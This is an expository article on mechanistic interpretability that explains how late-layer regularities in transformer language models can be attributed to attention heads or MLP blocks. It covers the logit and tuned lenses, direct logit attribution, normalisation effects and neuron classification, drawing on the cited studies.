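# Attributing stable behavioural regularities in language models to specific components

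## Attention heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. Nearly all large models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes the text through a stack of layers, from a dozen or so in small models to about a hundred in large ones. Researchers have found that many of these models behave similarly near the top of the stack. The most probable token may keep changing until these late layers, or the late layers may lower the probability of tokens that earlier layers had raised, or they may change the probability of the top token without replacing it. A late-layer regularity is a measurable pattern of this kind that appears in roughly the last quarter of the layers and recurs across prompts and models.

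A transformer has two kinds of working part, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attributing a behavioural regularity means establishing which of them produce it, which measuring the regularity alone cannot do. This task belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

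### One token position in one layer

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. Each position in the text then has its own vector, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, "is".

At the start, the vector for "is" holds nothing about France. Attention heads bring that in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, break the work of a head into three steps. The head multiplies the vector at each position by a learned matrix. It then takes a weighted average of the results over the current position and all earlier ones. Finally it multiplies that average by a second learned matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at the current position. In the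 notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a head adds this to position i:

head output at i = Σ (over j ≤ i) a_ij · x_j · W_OV

Here x_j is the vector at position j, W_OV is the product of the two matrices, and a_ij is the weight on position j. A separate calculation, which compares position i with each position j, sets the weights, so where a head attends is determined separately from what it copies. Elhage and colleagues point out that running each head alone and adding up the results is algebraically the same as the usual textbook method, which stacks the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Without this equivalence, it would make little sense to speak of one head's contribution.

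The MLP block works on the vector at "is" alone. It sees other positions only through what the heads have delivered. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function g to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix:

MLP output = g(x · W_in) · W_out

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret this formula as a bank of pattern detectors. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the text and then adds its own fixed vector to the output. To test this idea on a 16-layer model, they had graduate students examine the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled neurons. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. The team then converted each neuron's output vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was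 the one that followed the neuron's strongest fragment. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% from layer 11, against 0.0004% for a random guess. Some upper-layer neurons therefore seem to promote particular next tokens, which makes MLP blocks plausible sources of late-layer regularities. But 3.5% is a small minority, and the near-zero rates in earlier layers may only mean that those layers encode information differently from the output, a possibility that Geva and colleagues also raise.

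The usual summary is that attention heads move information between positions and MLP blocks transform it in place. Barez and colleagues rightly describe this as a tendency, because a head that attends mostly to its own position also transforms information in place, and Elhage and colleagues found such heads. The distinction is therefore not enough to establish which component is responsible for a given regularity.

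### From the sum to a prediction

Since every component only adds to the residual stream, the vector that leaves the last layer is a plain sum:

x_final = x_0 + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

where x_0 is the vector from the initial lookup and the outputs come from every layer. Two steps turn this into a prediction. The final normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its own size. In the common version, RMSNorm, that measure is the root mean square of the vector's entries; the older LayerNorm first subtracts their mean. Both then apply a learned scaling. The unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column per token in the vocabulary, then gives each token a score, its logit:

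logits = Norm(x_final) · W_U

Applying these two steps to the vector in an earlier layer is called the "logit lens", and it shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The table shows an invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens.

| | Logits: Paris, Lyon, Rome | Probabilities | Logit difference, Paris − Lyon | Entropy | KL divergence from the original |
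|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 2 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Paris lowered by 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| All logits halved | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.12 |

A single logit means little, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for Paris is 2 higher than the logit for Lyon, Paris is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 1.10 when three tokens share it equally. KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far a changed set of probabilities q has moved from the original p.

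The lower two rows have the same logit difference between Paris and Lyon, but for different reasons. In the first, something has lowered the Paris logit, and in the second, something has made the model less confident overall. A researcher who recorded only this difference could not distinguish the two cases. Recording the gap between Lyon and Rome as well would distinguish them, because it stays at 1 in the first case and shrinks to 0.5 in the second.

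### Why the sum does not settle the matter

Because the final residual stream is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks, researchers can multiply each term by the unembedding matrix to find its share of every logit. If the logit for Paris is 2 higher than the logit for Lyon, the heads might contribute 1.5 of that difference, the MLP blocks 0.4 and the initial vector 0.1. This method, called direct logit attribution, is a sensible place to start, but it does not settle whether a behaviour should be attributed to heads or MLP blocks, for two reasons.

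One is that later components take as input what earlier ones have written. Ferrando and colleagues show what this does in a stripped-down transformer with two layers, one head in each, no MLP blocks and no normalisation. If the heads act as fixed matrices W1 and W2, the output expands into four terms:

x·W_U + x·W1·W_U + x·W2·W_U + x·W1·W2·W_U

The last term is what the second head did with the first head's output. This accounting method assigns all of it to the second head, although it would vanish if either head were missing. If an MLP block sits between the two heads, its nonlinear function makes even this expansion impossible. Erasure also complicates attribution. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads erase earlier information by reading it and writing its negative. A late MLP block with a large negative contribution to Paris's logit might only be cancelling what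 a head wrote ten layers earlier, in which case the fall in the logit depends on both. Because components depend on each other, removing one also changes the outputs of others, sometimes in ways that make up for the loss, which is called compensation.

The other reason is the final normalisation, whose divisor depends on the whole sum. Suppose a late component adds a large vector to which the unembedding matrix assigns a score of zero for Paris, Lyon and Rome, so its contribution to each logit is counted as zero. If that vector doubles the size of x_final, the normalisation halves everything else, and the logits drop from 4, 2, 1 to 2, 1, 0.5, as in the last row of the table.

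In practice, researchers hold the divisor at its value from the actual run. Barez and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the divisor is a single number for a given input, so it rescales all contributions alike. This method correctly describes the actual run, and the shares still add up. But it doesn't correctly predict the output without a component, because removing the component would change the divisor.

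Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, they compared the fixed-divisor share of the correct token's logit with the head's true direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalising again. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the effect. In a copy of the model fine-tuned to run without normalisation, the discrepancy was exactly zero. In a control copy with the same amount of fine-tuning but its normalisation intact, it was 58%, so fine-tuning does not explain the improvement. These results cover only the heads of one small, old model, and there is no particular reason to expect 49% elsewhere. Still, the error is large enough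 that a modest lead of heads over MLP blocks in a fixed-divisor tally is not convincing evidence that heads contribute more.

### What differs between models

A claim that a regularity recurs across models must hold despite differences in their architecture. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP block reads the residual stream after that layer's attention heads have added to it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that the Pythia models instead run the heads and the MLP block in parallel from the same input. An MLP block in Pythia can therefore use the output of heads in earlier layers, but not of those in its own layer.

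Many recent models replace the single MLP block with a mixture of experts, a large set of smaller blocks from which a router picks a few for each token. The largest model in DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Kimi (2026) reports that its model K3 uses 16 of 896 experts. In such models, "the MLP block in layer 40" refers to a collection of experts, and two prompts may use quite different ones.

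These two models also depart from the plain sum. DeepSeek-V4 carries several residual streams in parallel, and every layer remixes them with weights that depend on the input, so later layers can change how much an earlier contribution counts. K3 uses Attention Residuals, which *Depth Memory* (2026) describes as making each layer's input a weighted average of earlier outputs. The network computes these weights as it runs, whereas an ordinary transformer weights all earlier outputs equally. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) warn that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly. Before removing streams from a small DeepSeek-type model, they had to freeze the mixing weights at their recorded values. The equation for x_final describes GPT-2, Pythia and the Llama models well enough, but it does not apply to some of the leading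 open models of 2026.

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. For DeepSeek-V4, this meant fine-tuning on chosen examples, reinforcement learning, and merging several specialist models into one. These steps change the weights but not the layout of heads and blocks, so a result from a base model may not hold for its instruction-tuned version.

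Models differ most visibly in depth. Layer 30 is near the top of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, but less than a third of the way up GPT-3, which has 96. Researchers therefore compare layers by relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total. Wolfram and Schein (2025) provide some evidence for this approach in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They fed 2,048 web texts to 24 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and identified each text's nearest neighbours at each layer, meaning the texts that produced the most similar vectors. Layers at similar relative depths in different models tended to agree on these neighbours more than layers at different depths did, but the match is loose. In their worked example, layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 40 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, at 94% and 95% of the way up, share 6 of a text's 10 nearest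 neighbours. But layer 10 of the Llama model and layer 20 of the Gemma model share 7 of 10, even though they are at 31% and 48%. "The last quarter" is a reasonable window for comparing models, but its boundaries are approximate.

### What would count as an answer

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network contributes only neutral reference values, and specific if removing it spares other behaviours. Barez and colleagues score each property. Necessity, for instance, is the fraction of performance lost when the component is removed, so a component whose removal cuts a logit difference from 2 to 0.5 scores 0.75. They advise comparing the necessity and sufficiency scores with those of randomly chosen components of matched size, since damage to any large part of a network tends to reduce performance.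 A component can be sufficient without being necessary, as when either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone.

It also helps to distinguish between what happens in the late layers, which components cause it, and how they cause it. "Paris's lead over Lyon shrinks from 2 to 1 in the last few layers" describes what happens, and would be true whether heads or MLP blocks were responsible. "Two heads in layer 30 reduce the lead" identifies the components. Those heads might be finding an earlier mention of Paris and lowering its logit, or they might be enlarging the whole vector so that the normalisation shrinks every logit. Deciding between these explanations requires an account of the mechanism. Researchers usually describe this as a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections that carry information between them.

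## Describing a late-layer regularity without naming its cause

A model computes logits only once, after its last layer. A claim such as "Paris's lead over Lyon shrinks from 2 to 1 in the last few layers" therefore depends on how the researcher turned the earlier layers' vectors into predictions. Most studies use either the logit lens or a trained variant, the tuned lens, and the two can give different results for the same run of the same model.

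### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

Let h_ℓ be the residual stream after layer ℓ. Every later layer adds something to it, so the model's real output is

logits = Norm(h_ℓ + everything added after layer ℓ) · W_U

The logit lens sets the later additions to zero:

logit lens = Norm(h_ℓ) · W_U

After the last layer there is nothing left to add, so the lens reproduces the model's output exactly.

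In GPT-2, the predictions obtained this way approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method works much less well on some other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the method's top token is often just the last input token.

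The logit lens can give misleading results partly because it treats the later layers' contributions as zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt, the lens leaves out a vector that the output step relies on. Layers may also encode the same information along different directions. Belrose and colleagues found that the pattern of variation in the residual stream drifts as the layers get further apart, and that it often changes sharply at the last layer. An unembedding matrix suited to the last layer can therefore decode an earlier one incorrectly.

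They measured the resulting bias by averaging the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text and comparing these averages with those of the final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens corrects each layer's vector before reading it:

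tuned lens = Norm(A_ℓ · h_ℓ + b_ℓ) · W_U

The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's vector into the form the last layer uses, and the vector b_ℓ approximates what later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues fit both for each layer, leaving the model unchanged, by minimising the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's output and not the true next token, training does not reward the lens for using information that the model does not use.

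As a check, they searched layer 18 of Pythia-410M for the directions that most influenced the lens, then erased each one in the running model by setting it to its average value. Directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

However, because the tuned lens is trained towards the final output, it can hide a real late-layer regularity. Suppose the last four layers lower the logit of "the" by 1 on every prompt. The tuned lens would learn to apply that reduction at earlier layers too, so the change would largely disappear from its readings. The logit lens would still show it, but the logit lens can also show a late change where the last layers have only re-encoded something already present. A pattern that appears under both lenses is therefore more credible than one that appears under either alone.

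The choice of lens can reverse the sign of a correlation. Belrose and colleagues defined a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. In Pythia-12B, they compared this depth with how late in training the model's answer to that prompt stopped changing. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

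### What studies of whole layers have found

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of their measurements used a million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. When they deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers in the GPT-2 and Pythia models, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, while deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers did about as much damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

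From this and other evidence, Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages. Early layers join word fragments into words and names ("detokenization"), and the next layers build up features of the context ("feature engineering"). Layers from about the midpoint turn these features into candidate tokens ("prediction ensembling"). The last layers narrow the choice by removing irrelevant features ("residual sharpening").

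The evidence for sharpening includes a general fall in logit-lens entropy towards the end of the network, along with more neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens. In another experiment, each layer in a block of five ran twice in a row. Repeating a block from the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the final prediction more than repeating an earlier one.

These results show that late layers, taken whole, tend to make predictions more confident, but not that they do so by removing irrelevant features, which is what "sharpening" was coined to mean. Because a whole layer contains both attention heads and an MLP block, the results also do not show which of these is responsible. Lad and colleagues (2025) call the four stages "a hypothesis" in the NeurIPS abstract, and caution that the boundaries between them are approximate and that individual tokens may follow different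 paths.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, concentrated on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, and on 10 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For each layer, they divided the length of the vector the layer adds by the length of the residual stream it adds to. This ratio was steady in the first half of the network, dropped around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. From about the same midpoint, the logit lens predictions began to approach the model's final prediction. The KL divergence between the two fell, and the overlap between their top five tokens rose sharply.

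Lad and colleagues also found that the output of the MLP blocks grows with depth and peaks in the final layers in all 16 models. This can be compatible with the result from Csordás and colleagues because Lad and colleagues measured the size of the output itself, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured its size relative to a residual stream that is also growing. If an MLP block's output doubles while the stream quadruples, its absolute size has doubled but its size relative to the stream has halved.

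Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers one at a time and measured how much each later layer's output changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the later layers' outputs, but it affected the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. Skipping such a layer only at earlier token positions had almost no effect on later positions, apart from a few layers at the top. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token. They used ten problems, which is a small sample for a general claim, although they report similar main results for other Llama and Qwen models.

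How late a model settles also depends on what it is predicting. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026). In the Pythia model and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top token around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When the Pythia model correctly answered a factual question with a three-token name, the first token reached the top around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The same model will therefore appear to settle later on a test set of factual questions than on one of ordinary prose.

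Gupta and colleagues call the overall pattern "Guess-then-Refine". After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens for more than 75% of Wikipedia extracts, compared with about a third of final predictions. About 80% of these early top-ranked tokens were no longer ranked first by the last layer.

But "guess" may be too strong a word. A lens that can extract almost no information about the context will do best in training by predicting how common each token is, so it would rank "the" first even if the model had made no guess. Under the logit lens, rare tokens rank first in the early layers instead. To test for bias, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top-ranked token in early layers. This makes a simple training bias less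 likely, but it doesn't show that "the" is an early guess that later layers revise.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before answering. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined nine such open-weight models on seven reasoning benchmarks. At the end of each written step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer. It was near chance in early layers, rose through the middle layers and often jumped near the final ones. "Late" here refers to depth in the network, not position in the written text, where the answer often came early. In 58% of the mismatches they detected between the internal answer and the text, the internal answer had already stabilised while the model kept writing.

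Li and colleagues removed the answer token's direction from the residual stream at four depths. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on ProsQA, a planning benchmark, this switched 55% of answers between right and wrong, and the effect peaked in the late layers. This was the largest effect they observed, but the test used only 20 questions, and the figure is for the most effective of four removal strengths. They say their results "do not establish a universal late-layer rule across all tasks".

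### Regularities that hold by construction

Some late-layer patterns would appear in any network, including one with random weights, so "the layers converge on the final prediction" is not a finding. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output, so its divergence from the final prediction must be zero, its top five tokens must match the model's top five, and the share of top tokens that will still change must be zero. If a researcher keeps only the questions that the model answered correctly, the correct token must also rank first at the last layer.

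When they converge is a finding. The table shows the KL divergence from the final prediction in two invented models.

| Share of layers completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The definition of the measure forces both curves to end at zero, but it doesn't determine how much of the descent happens in the late layers. Model A makes 25% of its descent in the last quarter of the layers, while Model B makes 87.5% of its descent there. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues learned from their curve that the descent starts around the middle of the network.

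The shape of a logit-lens curve can also be an artefact of the lens. The average KL divergence over many positions can never be smaller than the divergence between the two sets of average probabilities. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this second divergence, the lens's bias, is 4 to 5 bits for most of the network, so the curve must stay above 4 bits there before dropping to zero at the end. Much of that drop comes from the lens becoming accurate, so the curve alone doesn't show that the model settles on its prediction only in the last layers. The tuned lens removes most of this bias, but its training pulls every layer's reading towards the final prediction, which can make a model seem to settle earlier than it does.

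The way a researcher selects tokens can also force a pattern. If a researcher picks whichever incorrect token scores highest after layer 24 and tracks it to the final layer, its score will tend to fall, because a token chosen for an unusually high score at one layer will usually have a less extreme score at another. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the incorrect token before looking at any layer.

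Entropy doesn't have to fall across layers, whereas KL divergence from the model's final prediction must be zero at the last layer. If the last layers halved all the logits, for example, the model would grow less confident while still approaching its final prediction. The general fall in entropy that Lad and colleagues report is therefore informative in a way that a fall in KL divergence to zero is not, although it still depends on how accurately the logit lens decodes each layer.

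### Rewriting a loaded sentence

Consider the sentence "The last layers suppress the wrong answer." A researcher might write it after an experiment like the following, whose figures are invented:

*On 500 questions with one-word answers, the logit lens gives the correct answer an average lead of 0.5 over a wrong answer, chosen in advance, after layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. After layer 32, the last, the average lead is 2. Both readings come from the last token of the prompt. With the tuned lens, the lead grows from 0.9 to 2. The average gap between two wrong answers changes by less than 0.1. On 120 of the questions the lead shrinks, and the model gets most of these wrong.*

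Each part of the original sentence is a stronger claim than this. Making "the last layers" the subject implies that those layers are the cause, although they may only be acting on something a much earlier layer wrote. "Suppress" means that the wrong answer's logit goes down, but the lead also grows if the correct answer's logit goes up. "The wrong answer" implies that the layers target answers because they are wrong. The 120 exceptions count against that, since on most of those questions the late layers move the prediction towards an error.

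The neutral version is longer because it has to state eight things. The table lists each one, with an example of what can go wrong if a description omits it.

| What to state | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's | A layer's "contribution" can grow by one measure and shrink by another |
| Token position | Last token of the prompt | A reading from the middle of a written chain of reasoning passes for one from its end |
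| Depth range | After layer 24 to after layer 32, out of 32 | Readers cannot match the result to a model of another depth |
| Prompts | 500 questions with one-word answers | A test set full of nouns makes a model seem slow to settle |
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, base version | Readers assume that the result covers instruction-tuned versions |
| Readout | Logit lens, with the tuned lens as a check | A correlation can change sign with the lens |
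| Controls | Gap between two wrong answers | A change in the scale of all logits looks like a change to one answer |
| Exceptions | 120 questions on which the lead shrinks | An average hides cases that contradict the claim |

A measure of when something happens in a model needs a particularly careful definition. "The layer at which the model settles" might mean the first layer at which the final top-ranked token takes the lead, or the layer from which that token stays in the lead. If the token first leads at layer 5, drops back, and regains the lead for good at layer 27, the two definitions differ by 22 layers. Gupta and colleagues computed both and found similar patterns, which makes their ordering of word types more convincing.

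When models answer questions with fixed options, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options rise to the top of the ranking before the model chooses between them. They placed the switch between these two stages at the first layer where the options fill all the top places. To check this without a lens, they inserted the model's internal state from a sentiment question into its run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter if they did this at a layer before the switch, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it after.

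The layer they had identified matched this change in three models but not in Llama-3-8B. In that model, "neutral" was among the top tokens for the sentiment questions although it was not an option, so the definition placed the switch too late. All four models had both phases, and the mismatch came from the rule for locating the switch between them.

A mechanism-neutral description can include interventions, as long as they do not single out a component. For example, "deleting layer 31 halves the lead" is a causal claim about a layer, but it leaves open whether that layer's heads or its MLP block matter.

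### Phenomenon and mechanism

Philosophers of science similarly distinguish a phenomenon, which needs explaining, from the mechanism that produces it. According to Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, researchers usually get from one to the other by characterising the phenomenon, breaking the system into parts and operations (decomposition), and then working out which part performs which operation (localisation). If the phenomenon is that Paris gains on Lyon in the last quarter of the layers, the operations might include retrieving "France" from an earlier position and raising the score of its capital. Localisation would then involve deciding whether a head or an MLP block raises that score.

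On this view, the phenomenon determines what counts as part of the mechanism, so a mistake in describing it affects the rest of the analysis. A team trying to find the component that suppresses wrong answers will look for large negative contributions to the wrong answer's logit. It will probably find a component that makes one, even if Paris gained on Lyon only because Paris's logit rose.

One objection to stopping at the description is that it explains nothing. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that philosophers contrast mechanistic models with "merely descriptive" ones, which don't attempt to capture causes. Unlike a mechanistic explanation, a curve of logit differences doesn't show an engineer what to change to get a different result. It also gives little reason to expect the same pattern on a new kind of prompt.

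Reading an intermediate layer with a lens assumes that its vector already contains an unfinished prediction, which may be false in early layers. Words such as "guess", "commit" and "refine" build that assumption into the description of the results.

A description of a regularity can be useful without explaining it, for example by supporting prediction. Belrose and colleagues trained a detector on the tuned lens's layer-by-layer readings from normal prompts to Pythia-12B, then tested whether it could spot prompts containing an injected instruction to give a wrong answer. It was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and it didn't require knowing which heads or MLP blocks produced the unusual readings. The practical gain was modest, since an existing method that used only the middle layer's vectors did equally well on those five tasks and better on some of the others.

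Neutral descriptions also let researchers compare models before anyone knows how they work. Belrose and colleagues fitted a tuned lens to LLaMA-13B and used it without refitting on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The lens did no worse on chat text than one fitted to Vicuna, and on general text it was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse. Researchers can therefore use the same lens to compare the layers of a base model and a fine-tuned version, at least for this pair.

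The best reason to describe a regularity carefully is that the description narrows the search for its cause. Williams and colleagues argue that behavioural data can constrain hypotheses about mechanisms as well as supply things to explain. The layer-skipping results from Csordás and colleagues constrain such hypotheses at the level of layers. In Llama-3.1-70B, the output of most second-half layers at one position hardly affects later positions. So if a late attention head helps to produce a regularity by copying from earlier in the text, the information it copies was probably written in the first half of the network. Anyone proposing that the head relies on what late layers wrote at those earlier positions would have to explain why skipping those layers made so little difference.

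## Reading contributions from an unmodified run

Suppose a description shows that the logit for Paris rises relative to the logit for Lyon in the last quarter of the layers. The way to look for the components responsible that requires the least compute is to calculate each component's direct logit attribution, which takes only one run of the model.

### Dividing up a logit

Take a model with RMSNorm. Let r be the final normalisation's divisor, and let u_t be the unembedding matrix's column for token t, with the learned scaling already multiplied in. Then

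logit of t = (x_final · u_t) / r

Because x_final is a sum, the dot product splits into one term per component:

logit of t = (x_0 · u_t) / r + Σ (head output · u_t) / r + Σ (MLP output · u_t) / r

Each term is the direct logit attribution of one component. Replacing u_t with u_Paris − u_Lyon gives each component's share of the logit difference. These terms can be divided further because a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, and an MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons. A researcher can therefore calculate how much one head contributed to the logit difference by attending to "France", or how much a single neuron contributed.

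With r held at its value from the run, each component's share measures only the direct path, where the residual stream carries the component's vector unchanged to the unembedding matrix. If the component also changes what later heads and MLP blocks compute, that effect counts towards their shares instead.

### The bias towards late layers

Direct logit attribution favours late components because they have fewer other ways to affect the output. A head in layer 10 of a 32-layer model can also act through more than twenty later layers, and its attribution leaves out those indirect effects. The last MLP block has no later components to act through, so its attribution covers everything it does except its effect on r. Early components also tend to write in directions that the unembedding matrix decodes poorly, for the same reason that the logit lens works badly in early layers. We should therefore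 expect large attributions in the last quarter of the network even if earlier components matter just as much.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) discuss this bias in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* and test whether it explains their results. They looked for the attention heads that retrieve an answer from a long text. The benchmark they used, NoLiMa, hides one relevant sentence, the "needle", in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of other text and asks a question that requires understanding it. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write a vector that raises the logit of the answer, "Yuki". Older detection methods measure only where a head attends. Gema and colleagues instead add up each head's direct contributions to the correct token's logit from positions inside the needle, then subtract its contributions from the rest of the text, scaled to the same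 length.

Their score omits r instead of holding it fixed. At each answer token, r is the same for every head, so omitting it doesn't change how the heads rank at that token, but it does change how much each token counts in the average.

In the three Qwen3 models that Gema and colleagues tested, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads were all in the last quarter of the layers. In Gemma-3-12B, they ranged from the first layer to the last. Gema and colleagues warn that the late concentration does not by itself show that retrieval happens in late layers, since the score would tend to produce this pattern anyway. The first of their two checks replaced the plain unembedding with a tuned lens. In Gemma-3-27B, the high scores stayed in layers 35 to 60 of 62, and two heads in layer 11 also scored high.

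The second check used activation patching. They took one head's activation from a normal run, inserted it into a run with the needle removed or scrambled, and measured the change in the correct answer's logit lead. This captures effects through later components, including nonlinear ones. The ten highest-ranked heads were again mostly in upper layers (22 to 35 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and 35 to 45 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B). But only two of the ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the top ten by direct contribution.

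So the late concentration seems to be real in these models, but the ranking of individual heads depends heavily on the method. Patching one head at a time is also imperfect, because it can underrate a head when other heads do the same thing. Gema and colleagues recommend treating their top heads as a group. Disabling the top 50 in Qwen3-8B cut a score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero, while disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

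They also disabled the heads with the most negative scores, and retrieval hardly suffered. They say these heads raise the correct answer's logit from positions outside the needle, and conclude that a large contribution to that logit is not enough to make a head matter. But by their own derivation, a head that attends to the needle and lowers the correct answer's logit also gets a negative score. The group may therefore include heads of this second kind, and removing them would not be expected to harm retrieval, so the control is weaker than it looks.

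Attention weight can be a better guide than direct contribution to which heads matter. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads in Gemma-3-27B by attention weight alone, using the same comparison between the needle and other text. Disabling the top 20 heads by attention weight left an overlap score of 0.118, while disabling the top 20 by direct contribution left a score of 0.369.

### Classifying neurons by their weights

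Multiplying a GPT-2 neuron's fixed output vector by the unembedding matrix shows how the neuron would change every token's logit per unit of activation, without running the model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) sorts neurons into classes by the distribution of these effects, mainly using its kurtosis and skew. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have effects far larger than the rest, and skew shows whether the extreme effects are mostly positive or negative.

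| Class | What the neuron does when active | How to recognise it from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a related set of tokens, such as years | High kurtosis, positive skew |
| Suppression | Lowers a related set of tokens, such as those with an opening bracket | High kurtosis, negative skew |
| Partition | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the other | High variance |
| Entropy | Rescales all the logits through the final normalisation | Large weights, but almost no variation in its effects on tokens |

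In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network. At the very end, the mix shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

Individual neurons were much less consistent. Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations on 100 million tokens to find neurons that responded to the same inputs in every seed. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation with neurons in the other models exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 Medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small met this threshold. The proportion of suppression neurons in the last layers can evidently be stable across seeds even when few of the neurons have close counterparts.

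Suppression neurons were more active when the next token did belong to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for instance, tended to activate just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that together with prediction neurons they produce a better-calibrated estimate. These neuron classes therefore do not show that late MLP blocks suppress wrong answers, since a large negative contribution to a candidate's logit is compatible with that candidate being correct.

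### A contribution that attribution misses

Entropy neurons can have a large effect on the output even though their direct attribution is zero. Suppose the final logits for three tokens would be 4, 2 and 0 without one such neuron. The neuron writes a vector at right angles to the rest of the residual stream and √3 times as long, in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. This makes the final vector √(1 + 3) = 2 times as long, so normalisation halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0.

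| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Relative length of the final vector | 1 | 2 |
| Logits | 4, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Lead over the second token | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron's direct attribution to each logit | none | 0, 0, 0 |

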